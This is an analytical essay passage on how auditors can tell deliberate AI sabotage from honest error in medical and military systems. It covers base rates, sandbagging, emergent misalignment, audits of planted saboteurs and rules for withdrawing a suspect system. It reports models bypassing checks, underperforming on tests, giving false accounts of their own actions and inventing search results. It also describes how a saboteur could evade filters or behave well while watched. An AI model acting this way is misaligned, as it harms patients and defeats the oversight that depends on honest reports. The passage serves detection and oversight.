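The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. Even if only one innocent nurse in a million would have as many deaths on her shifts as the suspect had, the probability that the suspect is innocent is not necessarily one in a million.

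Suppose that one nurse in 5 million murders patients and always produces a cluster of this size, and that about one innocent nurse in a million has such a cluster by chance. Among 5 million nurses, there will be one murderer and about five innocent nurses with such clusters. A nurse picked out only because of her cluster therefore has about a 5 in 6 chance of being innocent. Other evidence, such as the altered wills and medical records in Harold Shipman's case, can change those odds greatly.

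### Other causes

Evidence that a cluster of harms is more than chance is not necessarily evidence of a crime. In 1988 an epidemiologist testified that the probability of so many cardiac arrests occurring by chance under the care of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the evidence showed that she was present but did not link her to any criminal act.

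Green and colleagues describe a cluster of baby deaths in Toronto that first raised suspicion of a nurse. New latex products in feeding tubes and bottles later emerged as a possible cause. On an English neonatal ward, deaths increased on the date the hospital changed its milk formula supplier.

A work schedule can also create a false link between a nurse and patient deaths. In another of their examples, a nurse works mostly mornings, when more patients die. Adjusting for the time of day raises the p-value for the link from 0.017 to 0.378, which is no evidence against the nurse.

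The hours when an AI system is used can also affect how many harms are linked to it. A hospital that uses its scan reader mainly at night, when it has few radiologists and many emergencies, could have more missed findings than one that uses the same system by day. Careful record-keeping can also raise the number. De Berk may have had more recorded incidents partly because she was conscientious and noticed emergencies sooner. Likewise, a military headquarters that checks every strike afterwards will find more false targets than one that seldom checks.

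### How many systems were watched

If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that 8 or more will fall on a given day is less than 1 percent. But Green and colleagues calculate a 93 percent chance that at least one day will have 8 or more. People who remember only that day will think something caused the cluster.

An auditor who monitors 500 hospitals by testing for 20 kinds of error each month runs 120,000 tests a year. If each test has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor should expect about 120 false alarms a year.

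### An AI product in 500 hospitals

Suppose 500 hospitals use the same AI product, and an auditor tests each one once for excess harm. One hospital has an excess that would occur by chance in 1 in 1,000 hospitals without sabotage. If there were no sabotage at any of the 500, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 percent, so the result is unremarkable for the group as a whole.

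Bayes' rule gives the probability of sabotage at that hospital, but it requires a base rate, which nobody knows. Suppose sabotage affects 1 hospital in 10,000 and produces an excess this large 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that 1 hospital in 500 has an innocent local cause, such as a faulty scanner, that produces such an excess half of the time. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 such products, or 500,000 hospitals in total.

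| Situation at the hospital | Hospitals | Share with such an excess | Hospitals with such an excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Innocent local cause | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Neither | 498,950 | 0.1% | 499 |

Of the 1,039 hospitals with such an excess, 40 have a saboteur, or about 4 percent. The auditor should conclude that this hospital needs a closer look, but that sabotage is still unlikely. Reporting a 99.9 percent probability of sabotage would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

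The probability that sabotage caused an excess depends on how common sabotage is. If it affected 1 hospital in 100, it would explain about 80 percent of such excesses. But sabotage that common should have caused an excess at about four of the 500 hospitals using the product, and only one hospital had an excess.

The next step is to repeat the test on new cases from the same hospital. If the excess appears again, 32 of the 40 hospitals with a saboteur would remain, along with 250 of the 500 with an innocent local cause and, on average, about 0.5 with neither. This would almost rule out chance and raise the probability of sabotage to about 11 percent. An innocent local cause would still be nearly eight times as likely as sabotage, so the auditor would learn more from examining the scanner than from a third test.

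### Comparing identical copies

Gill and colleagues had to guess how much honest nurses differ, but an auditor can measure how much error rates differ among copies of one model used in hundreds of hospitals.

Suppose that each of the 500 hospitals has 500 cases with known outcomes, and that the AI misses 4 percent on average. If every hospital had the same true rate, 35 or more misses would be roughly a one-in-a-thousand result. But if differences in patients and scanners make the true rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, about 1 in 40 hospitals would have that many misses without any sabotage, or about a dozen of the 500. The auditor should estimate this variation from the other hospitals before calling any excess a one-in-a-thousand result.

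An auditor can also compare copies more directly, by giving the suspect hospital's 500 cases to a copy from a hospital with an ordinary error rate. No court could have had another nurse repeat de Berk's 142 shifts with the same children. If the second copy also misses about 35 cases, the suspect copy is no worse than the others, and either the scans are unusually hard or the model handles this kind of scan badly everywhere. If it misses only 20, something differs between the two installations, such as the model's version, its settings or the way the hospital's software feeds it images. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two model files would show whether someone had altered one of them.

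The copy must receive everything the suspect system received, including the instructions and any patient details with each scan. The auditor should also repeat the comparison with the hospital's name removed, because a model that did worse whenever that name appeared would do so in every copy. A military headquarters could run its stored target images through another command's copy in the same way.

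The comparison fails if every copy does the same harm everywhere, because exchanging cases between copies would make no difference. The auditor would then need a reference independent of the model, as they would if the baseline already included sabotage.

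## Telling deliberate sabotage from honest error

An auditor who has ruled out chance and found no faulty scanner still has to explain why the system made harmful errors. An AI system that can't detect a tumour and one that detects it but deliberately omits it will both report a clear scan. To tell them apart, the auditor has to study how the errors vary with the circumstances.

### What "deliberate" means for an AI

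An auditor can judge whether sabotage was deliberate without knowing whether the AI has wishes or feelings. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about investigating AI misbehaviour, treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many situations. By that standard, sabotage is deliberate if the system chooses an output because the output is harmful, and would choose differently if that output were harmless.

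Suppose an AI forecasts too few spare parts for a squadron that is about to deploy. An auditor then gives it the same records but says the squadron is about to disband, so a shortage would hurt nobody. An AI that can't forecast well would make the same error again. If the forecast becomes accurate, the error seems to depend on whether a shortage would do harm.

The essay draws a slightly different line, calling a bad action misalignment if the system knew that the action went against the user's intent. Some misalignment in this sense is not sabotage. In one of the essay's cases, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from China, to add an automatic check to some software and save one file. Errors already in the software blocked the save, and in 13 percent of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

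The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work. It used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and when they asked it about the task as an outsider, it never advised leaving the errors alone. They found no attempts to cover up the workaround, though they say their test could have missed them. A scan-reading AI with the same habit might skip the last images of a long scan. That would harm patients, but only as a by-product of saving effort.

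Auditors should write down what would count as deliberate sabotage before they start testing. A review of 445 AI evaluations, reported in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A hospital needs to know why an AI system missed a woman's cancer in order to protect later patients, even though the harm to her is the same whatever the cause. If the system can't recognise faint tumours in dense tissue, more training examples may help. If it recognises them but deliberately leaves them out of its reports, those examples would teach it nothing new, and the hospital would also have to doubt everything else the system does.

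The essay's example is a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

Alarming behaviour often has an innocent cause. The essay lists ten cases in which researchers looked more closely and found a plausible benign explanation. *Model Incrimination*, a related conference paper, recommends reading a model's written reasoning for possible motives and then testing them by changing the model's environment. Because nobody can directly verify why a model acted, the paper accepts a motive only when independent experiments support it. An auditor can look for six kinds of evidence of sabotage, but an honest system can also produce each of them.

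### The system can do the task elsewhere

If an AI that reads scans misses tumours at one hospital but finds equally faint ones at another, a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the misses. An auditor can check for this pattern by testing the AI at both hospitals on equally difficult scans whose diagnoses are already known.

The innocent explanation for uneven performance is that an AI system's ability varies between tasks. In one study, GPT-5.5 made unsafe or premature recommendations on a fifth of the cancer questions, yet another evaluation recorded no errors for it on stroke. Two sets of scans that look equally hard to a radiologist may also differ in a way that affects only the software, such as how the scanner compresses its images.

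A system can even give a wrong answer because of its training when it has the right one available. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took a finished language model, Qwen3.6-27B, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers when writing in its own words, but when it had to choose between a wrong answer and the true one, it still gave the true one a higher probability. An auditor who compared the two formats would discover that the model could do better, but the cause might be either an outsider who planted the bad examples or a careless employee who mislabelled them.

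The comparison can also reveal a medical device that does worse in official tests than it could. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test sandbagging. *Sandbagging in AI as Medical Devices* (Forte, 2025) distinguishes between developers who show regulators a deliberately limited version of a product and AI systems that underperform on their own. Forte argues that British and European rules rely too heavily on documents to detect either, and that the FDA's monitoring of devices after approval is more promising. The paper is a literature review that has not been peer reviewed. The underperformance it describes occurred in models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned, so it does not show that any device in clinical use has sandbagged.

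A device that deliberately underperformed on its approval test would set its baseline error rate too high, so later sabotage could pass for normal performance. But an honest device could also do worse in the test than in use if the test cases were harder than those in an ordinary clinic.

### Errors that depend on who benefits or who is watching

An auditor can use paired testing to find out whether a system does worse for one group of patients or one country's units. The auditor can also compare the system's outputs when it has reason to expect a check with its outputs when it doesn't. Errors that harm only one group, or that appear only when nobody seems to be checking, are harder to attribute to a lack of skill.

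But honest systems often harm one group more than another. Models reading chest X-rays were more likely to classify sick patients as healthy when those patients came from underserved groups (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*). The rate was higher still for some people in two such groups, such as Hispanic women. Language models have since shown similar gaps. In the study by McCalla and colleagues, they almost never diagnosed anorexia in Latin American men.

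A diagnostic model could miss pneumonia in uninsured patients without anyone intending it to. If doctors in the past overlooked the disease in these patients, their records would describe many sick people as healthy, and a model trained on those records would learn to do the same. To the patients, the result would look the same as sabotage aimed at the uninsured.

An auditor can look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. If old records caused the gap, other developers' models trained on similar records should have it too, and it should appear whether or not anyone will check the answer. If only one developer's model has the gap, and only when no one will check the answer, sabotage becomes more likely.

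Experts can still disagree after tests of this kind, as they did over OpenAI's o3. In that experiment, models took an arithmetic test after reading a notice that any model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. Both o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes scored worse than they could have.

In *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues suspected that the models had read the notice as an instruction to score low. They removed the parts that R1 had found confusing, without telling either model to do its best, and both stopped underperforming. They attributed the low scores to confusion.

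A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. In that study, o3 had underperformed when a high score would stop it from being deployed or make it lose knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. One of the post's authors replied that the earlier prompt had mentioned deployment, which might have confused the model only in the first situation. The researcher then produced results from prompts that didn't mention deployment, and many showed the same difference. The author accepted that these results answered the objection and regretted how strongly the post had worded its conclusion about o3, but still thought the post's tests pointed to confusion.

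The critic's broader warning applies to hospitals too. Almost any misbehaviour will disappear under some change of circumstances, so its disappearance doesn't establish the cause. Before each test, the auditor should write down how the system would behave if it were confused and how it would behave if it were committing sabotage, and choose conditions in which these predictions differ.

### Errors that point one way

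If a system is merely unreliable, its errors should scatter in all directions. A saboteur's errors should lean toward harm. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by giving a model the same question many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average.

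Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams, and an auditor asks each of two systems for the dose 30 times. The first system's doses average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so its average squared error is 0² + 10² = 100, all of it variance. The second system's doses average 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so its average squared error is 10² + 3² = 109, of which 8 percent is variance. The two systems are about equally inaccurate, but the second consistently gives too little.

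Hägele and colleagues applied this method to models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, however, the share due to variance stayed the same or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, a consistent harmful error on a long task would be unusual for an honest system, and therefore better evidence of sabotage.

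Critics doubt that the results support such a forecast. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the question. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge one difficulty, which is that models reason longer about harder questions, but they found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at a single question.

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes an objection that matters more to an auditor, which is that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a tendency to do harm. For example, a model that learned an outdated dosing guideline will give the same wrong dose every time. The hot mess paper's researchers conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications for AI safety, but replied that a deceptive model would also show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome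 its users don't want. Both points can be true, since deliberate sabotage should usually produce bias even though most bias has an ordinary cause.

The auditor can learn more by comparing the direction of the errors across tasks. An honest system with a calibration fault might set every dose 10 percent too low. If a system sets antibiotics too low and sedatives too high, a single fault of that kind can't explain both errors. An aim to harm patients could explain them, but so could two separate faults, and the auditor would have to look for those.

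Scattered errors don't show that a system is honest either, because a saboteur that spoiled a random tenth of its doses would also increase the variance. But distinguishing bias from variance helps with repairs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. A hospital could therefore reduce an honest system's scatter by asking for each dose several times and averaging the answers, but this would not correct a consistent underdose.

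### False accounts of what the system did

An AI that reads scans might report that it compared a new scan with last year's when the log shows it never opened the old file. If a person lied like this, it would suggest that they had something to hide.

A language model's account of its own actions is weaker evidence than a person's, because the model composes it in the same way as any other text and may have no reliable record of what it did. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking opened a file containing a secret number that it was supposed to guess. When the researchers asked whether reading the file had been legitimate, it said yes 80 percent of the time. When it reviewed the same record as an outside observer, it never said yes.

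A model can also give a false account for reasons unrelated to harm. DeepSeek-R1 gave deceptive reports about a sabotaged evaluation 46.9 percent of the time when an earlier copy of itself had supposedly done the tampering, but only 7.4 percent of the time when a whistleblowing developer had. Singh and colleagues think the model was trying to stay consistent with what it took to be its past behaviour. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Anthropic investigated a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after its search turned up defamatory claims about the company. The model had apparently taken the claims for a planted attack of the kind it was trained to ignore.

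Auditors should check how often the system gives false accounts of work that caused no harm. If an AI that reads scans falsely claims to have opened old files in about 20 percent of cases, whether or not it missed a tumour, then a false claim in a case with a missed tumour has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is little evidence of sabotage. The evidence is stronger if the false claims appear almost only in cases with harmful errors.

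### Errors that recur on rerunning

The auditor can also rerun the system repeatedly on the same input. If the harmful output appears in one of 30 reruns, it may have been a random slip, but if it appears in 27, something in the model or the input is producing it.

Errors caused by a gap in knowledge also recur, however, and some image-reading programs always give the same answer to the same image. For such a program, recurrence is equally likely under sabotage and honest error, so it does not help distinguish them. Recurrence is more useful as a starting point for other tests, because the auditor can change one detail at a time, such as the patient's name, and see when the error stops.

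An error that doesn't recur when the system is rerun is also hard to interpret. If the system makes the error in 1 percent of runs, there is a 74 percent chance that 30 reruns won't reproduce it. Reruns may differ from the original run if the system used a live database that has since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore recommends saving the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and suggests that a language model could simulate the missing services.

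### Reasoning and internal activity

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A plan to cause harm in that text is usually much stronger evidence of deliberate sabotage than any pattern of errors, since an honest system would rarely write one.

Honest systems sometimes write incriminating reasoning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then misbehaved on purpose, apparently because they thought the test called for it. Written reasoning can also leave out what actually produced the answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence of honesty.

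Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. They found a pattern that is most active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The pattern's strength correctly separated every misaligned model in the study from the others.

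Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had an easier task than an auditor would, because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had a clean copy of the model for comparison. Few hospitals could get that kind of access to a supplier's model. A pattern associated with villainous characters might also be active for an innocent reason, such as the model reading a patient's account of being assaulted.

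### How wrong medical advice can make a model harmful

The same experiments show that training a model to give wrong answers can make it harmful in general, which makes honest error harder to distinguish from sabotage. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They then tested each copy on 44 prompts, many unrelated to its training. One copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct advice did not become malicious. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

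Training on subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than training on absurd ones. In the health domain, a mild effect appeared when 25 percent of the training answers were wrong. The toxic persona pattern became more active when only 5 percent were wrong, although responses to the 44 prompts still showed no effect at that level.

The effect doesn't occur in every model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four models it tested, after training on each of three harmful datasets, one of which was bad medical advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation and found a negligible effect in two small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90 percent of the model's performance on its task.

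Villegas-Suarez and colleagues offer a partial explanation, suggesting that misalignment comes from asserting what the model still represents as false. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with mildly wrong training answers to over 60 percent with the most wrong ones. They then taught the model single false facts about recent events. It misbehaved most when its internal activity still favoured the true fact, and least when it accepted the false one. Across the 12 facts, the correlation between continued belief in the true fact and misbehaviour was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

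They also argue that a true update could have the same effect if it contradicts what the model learned before. A hospital might create this problem by teaching a model a revised treatment guideline, although the experiment did not use medical guidelines.

An auditor who finds mislabelled scans in the training data has not shown that the system's present errors are honest. Even accidental mislabelling could have produced a model that now chooses harmful answers, and the auditor has to test for that separately. The damage may be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and gave it about 140 examples of correct health advice, after which its rate of misaligned answers fell to about 0.5 percent. They caution that other kinds of misbehaviour may not be so easy to correct.

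### An audit of planted saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in January 2026 to test whether auditors can recognise a saboteur. Its researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify each of the five without knowing which was which.

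An automated auditor first ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Bowman read its reports and some of the most suspicious conversations. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model, so he classified all five correctly. Random guessing would do this once in 32 attempts on average.

The strongest evidence included a conversation in which a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

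On its own, the automated auditor clearly exposed only one of the three models. It usually flagged the other two models' incriminating conversations correctly, but their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, and its summaries omitted the best evidence. An average over thousands of conversations hides a few extreme ones, which is also why a sum of suspicion scores is poor at detecting concentrated sabotage. Bowman succeeded because he looked individually at the conversations with the highest scores.

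The experiment shows that this audit can catch saboteurs that behave openly. Anthropic had not trained the three models to hide their aims or to behave well when they recognised a test, and Treutlein and colleagues leave both to future work. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice them. But the benign models behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells, which made them harder to clear of suspicion.

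Auditors did much worse in a later study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Humans scored 0.59 and the best AI auditor scored about 0.74, where chance is 0.50.

### Testing a scan reader and a chatbot

Investigators can combine the six kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The table gives results and ratios for two cases. The first is a hypothetical hospital AI that reads chest scans and also receives each patient's record. Among patients who have pneumonia, it misses the disease in 24 percent of the uninsured and 4 percent of the insured. The second is the military incident involving the false report about the Chinese ship. Published accounts of that incident describe no tests of this kind on the chatbot, so the table's results and ratios are invented for both cases.

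| Evidence | Scan reader | Likelihood ratio | Chatbot | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the task elsewhere | Finds equally faint pneumonias in insured patients | 1.5 | Usually identifies cargo correctly from similar documents | 2 |
| Depends on who benefits or watches | Misses more when only the insurance entry changes | 4 | Drops the nuclear claim if the ship is Greek | 3 |
| Points one way | Makes more misses but no more false alarms | 1.5 | Its few errors about other ships all exaggerate the threat | 2 |
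| False account | Gives no account of its work | 1 | Cites an intercepted message that does not mention the cargo | 2 |
| Recurs | Always gives the same answer to the same input | 1 | Repeats the claim in 27 of 30 reruns | 1.5 |
| Reasoning or internal activity | Shows no sign of an aim | 0.5 | Shows no sign of an aim | 0.5 |
| All six multiplied | | 4.5 | | 18 |

Changing the ship's nationality, for example, might remove the nuclear claim for 90 percent of sabotaging chatbots and 30 percent of honest ones, which gives a ratio of 3. The figure for honest chatbots is high because they may have read many news stories that connect Chinese ships with weapons and few that connect Greek ones. The last ratio is 0.5 because half of saboteurs would show some sign of their aim, so finding no sign counts slightly in the chatbot's favour.

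If 1 in 1,000 similar incidents is sabotage, the combined ratio raises the odds of sabotage by the chatbot from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of about 1.8 percent. The last column below shows the result if the chatbot's reasoning had instead contained a plan to provoke an attack on the ship. If half of saboteurs and 1 in 1,000 honest chatbots would write such a plan, the ratio for that evidence is 500 and the combined ratio is 18,000.

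| Share of similar incidents that are sabotage | Scan reader | Chatbot | Chatbot that wrote a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 15% |

The true base rate could be lower than any of these. At 1 in 100,000, honest error would still be more likely than sabotage even if the auditor found a written plan. The auditor would then need to find out why the chatbot wrote the plan, for instance whether the analyst had asked it how an enemy might start a war.

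Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the system is a saboteur, and often they aren't. Those news stories about Chinese ships could explain three of the chatbot's results. An honest chatbot biased by them would identify other cargo correctly, drop the claim for a Greek ship and exaggerate the threat from other Chinese vessels. If 30 percent of honest chatbots had this bias, and it always produced all three results, the three together would have a ratio of about 2 instead of 12. The combined ratio would fall from 18 to about 3.

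If another developer's chatbot were given the same documents and also made the nuclear claim only for the Chinese ship, the news stories would become the better explanation.

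## Acting on an alarm

The probability of sabotage may stay at a few percent for weeks while an AI system keeps working on patients or targets. A hospital or headquarters therefore has to respond to an alarm before it knows the cause.

### The order of response

A full response includes seven steps:

- Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, inputs, instructions and settings to storage the AI can't reach, and save the exact version of the model. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital has to ask the supplier to keep that version, because an update could replace it overnight.
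- Restrict the most harmful functions. For example, a hospital can stop the AI from editing dosing protocols and let it go on drafting letters.
- Compare the system with copies at other sites.
- Fall back to another method, such as radiologists reading scans without the AI.
- Notify the supplier, the regulator, other users and any patients who may have come to harm.
- Investigate the cause.
- Restore the system, starting with its least harmful functions.

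The best order depends on whether staff suspect a single act or a slow decline.

| Order | Suspected single act | Suspected slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block the act and the function behind it | Preserve the evidence |
| 2 | Preserve the evidence | Compare with other sites |
| 3 | Fall back to another method | Restrict the riskiest uses |
| 4 | Notify other sites, the supplier and the regulator | Notify the supplier and the regulator |
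| 5 | Compare with other sites | Investigate |
| 6 | Investigate | Fall back if the evidence becomes strong enough |
| 7 | Restore | Restore |

If an AI has just raised the standard dose of a blood thinner, each hour exposes more patients, so a pharmacist should reverse the change at once. She should also remove the AI's permission to edit, rather than restart or reinstall the software, which could erase the evidence. Other hospitals with the same product need a warning that day, before anyone has compared the copies, because theirs could make the same change.

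If an AI scan reader misses one extra finding per 100 reports, a hospital that processes 200 reports a day will have about two extra misses a day. At that rate, the hospital can take a few days to find out whether the rise is real. If it changed the system first, it could no longer test the version that triggered the alarm.

In both cases, staff should avoid mentioning the alarm in any email or chat the AI can read, because a saboteur that knew about the investigation could behave well until it ended. They should also secure the evidence before they tell the supplier, which may have caused the problem or hurry to replace the faulty version.

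Restoring the system is simplest when investigators have found a cause, such as a bad update that the hospital can reverse. If they haven't, the hospital can let the AI read scans for a few weeks without anyone acting on its answers, then restore one function at a time. An AI that is sabotaging its work might behave well during that trial, so the most dangerous functions should stay off for longer. The hospital should set the conditions for restoring the system before any alarm, because staff who depend on a tool will want it back as soon as its error rate looks normal.

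### The probability at which withdrawal becomes right

Suppose a hospital group's AI reads 6,000 scans a month, and an auditor finds a suspicious remark in its written reasoning. An honest copy of the system misses a finding in 4 percent of scans, and radiologists reading alone miss one in 6 percent. If the system is sabotaging its work, the auditor expects it to miss a finding in 12 percent of scans. One miss in 20 leads to a death, and the investigation will take a month.

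| Deaths from missed findings in the month | If the system is honest | If it is sabotaging |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using it | 12 | 36 |
| Withdraw it | 18 | 18 |

If p is the probability of sabotage, keeping the system leads to 12 + 24p deaths on average. That exceeds the 18 deaths expected if the system is withdrawn when p is above 25 percent. At 5 percent, withdrawing the system would lead to about five more deaths than keeping it.

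In general, withdrawal is right when p, the probability that the system is a saboteur, is above B/(B + H). B is the harm withdrawal does if the system is honest (here, 6 deaths), and H is the harm withdrawal prevents if the system is a saboteur (here, 18 deaths).

The auditor can often do better than either choice by testing first. A sequential test with 1 percent false positives and 90 percent power needs about 70 rereads on average to detect a rise from 4 to 12 percent, by Wald's approximation. If that took two days, the delay would cause about 1.2 more deaths if the system were a saboteur and none if it were honest.

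If radiologists have time to read every scan after the AI is withdrawn, they also have time to do so while it is still running. The hospital could have them record their own findings first, then let the AI add findings but never remove any. A sabotaging AI could then add false findings, but it couldn't cause more missed findings than there would be if the radiologists worked alone.

The threshold depends on the size of the suspected harm. If sabotage raised the miss rate only to 5 percent, the AI would still miss fewer findings than the radiologists, and withdrawing it would lead to more deaths even if the auditor were certain of the sabotage. But a hospital that knew its AI was a saboteur could hardly assume that the harm would stay that small.

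When the alarm comes from a rise in errors, p should be the probability that the tool has become this much worse for any reason, including innocent faults. In the earlier example of one AI product in 500 hospitals, sabotage explained 4 percent of the alarming results and innocent local causes explained another 48 percent. If a faulty update had pushed the miss rate to 12 percent, withdrawing the tool would be right even though sabotage was unlikely.

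The threshold can be far lower when the suspected sabotage is a single act. Suppose that pausing an AI's edits to dosing protocols for a month would injure one patient by delaying useful changes, while a sabotaged protocol would injure 500. The hospital should then pause the edits if the probability of sabotage is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2 percent.

### Withdrawal during military operations

Suppose an AI helps a headquarters find enemy missile launchers before they fire, which saves 20 lives a week. If the AI is a saboteur, it also passes on false targets, and the strikes on them kill 180 civilians a week. Let p be the probability that it is a saboteur. Withdrawing the AI leads to 20 more deaths a week from missiles, and keeping it leads to an expected 180p civilian deaths a week, so withdrawal is right when p is above about 11 percent.

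If officers check every target against a fresh image and catch 80 percent of the false ones, the expected loss falls to 36p and the threshold rises to 56 percent. This assumes the check is quick enough that the launchers don't escape. During a ceasefire, the AI might save only one life a week. Without the image check, the threshold would then fall to about 0.6 percent, and the commander could withdraw the system on a slight suspicion.

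The harm from withdrawing the AI also depends on how well people can do the work without it. A headquarters that has cut its targeting staff may have no one to take over. Commanders should therefore practise working without the system in peacetime and measure how much slower they are.

An enemy could exploit a commander who withdraws systems too readily by planting a rumour of sabotage or a few suspicious lines in a log, which might be much easier than attacking the targeting system itself. The commander should look for evidence that an enemy couldn't easily fake, such as a mismatch between the model file in use and the original's fingerprint, which is stored elsewhere.

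### Reporting duties for medical AI

American and European medical device rules set deadlines that apply even if the investigation is unfinished. The table lists the main ones in force in late 2026.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, EU | Serious threat to public health | National authority | 2 days |
| Manufacturer, EU | Death or unexpected serious decline in a person's health | National authority | 10 days |
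| Manufacturer, EU | Other serious incident | National authority | 15 days |
| Manufacturer, US | Event needing action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Manufacturer, US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 days |
| Hospital, US | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, US | Serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

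Nobody has to prove sabotage, or even a fault, before reporting. In the United States, the duty to report begins when information "reasonably suggests" that a device may have contributed to the harm. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a report if a causal link is reasonably possible. It also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect later study of the cause.

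The European regulation requires member states only to encourage hospitals to report, but some national laws, including Germany's, make reporting mandatory. American hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they may report them to the FDA or to a service such as ECRI's.

These rules are better suited to reporting a wildly wrong dose than a slow decline in performance. If the AI misses a faint tumour, the miss may look like a known limit of the device, so nobody files a report. The EU partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers choose the statistical method in advance, so regulators should check that it could detect a small rise.

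If an outsider may have tampered with the system, Europe's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity can also apply. It requires larger hospitals to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and say whether they suspect a malicious act.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. Hospitals would then have to keep logs for at least six months. If they had reason to think a system presented a risk, they would also have to suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. The duty to suspend could conflict with the calculation above when the alternative to a suspect tool would lead to more deaths.

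### What applies to military AI

The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers a scan reader sold to both civilian and army hospitals, but not a targeting system.

To govern military AI, states rely on the law of armed conflict and their own internal rules. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. It also requires personnel to report credible information about possible war crimes up the chain of command. These rules might expose the bombing of a school, but they don't require anyone to report a gradual rise in a model's errors.

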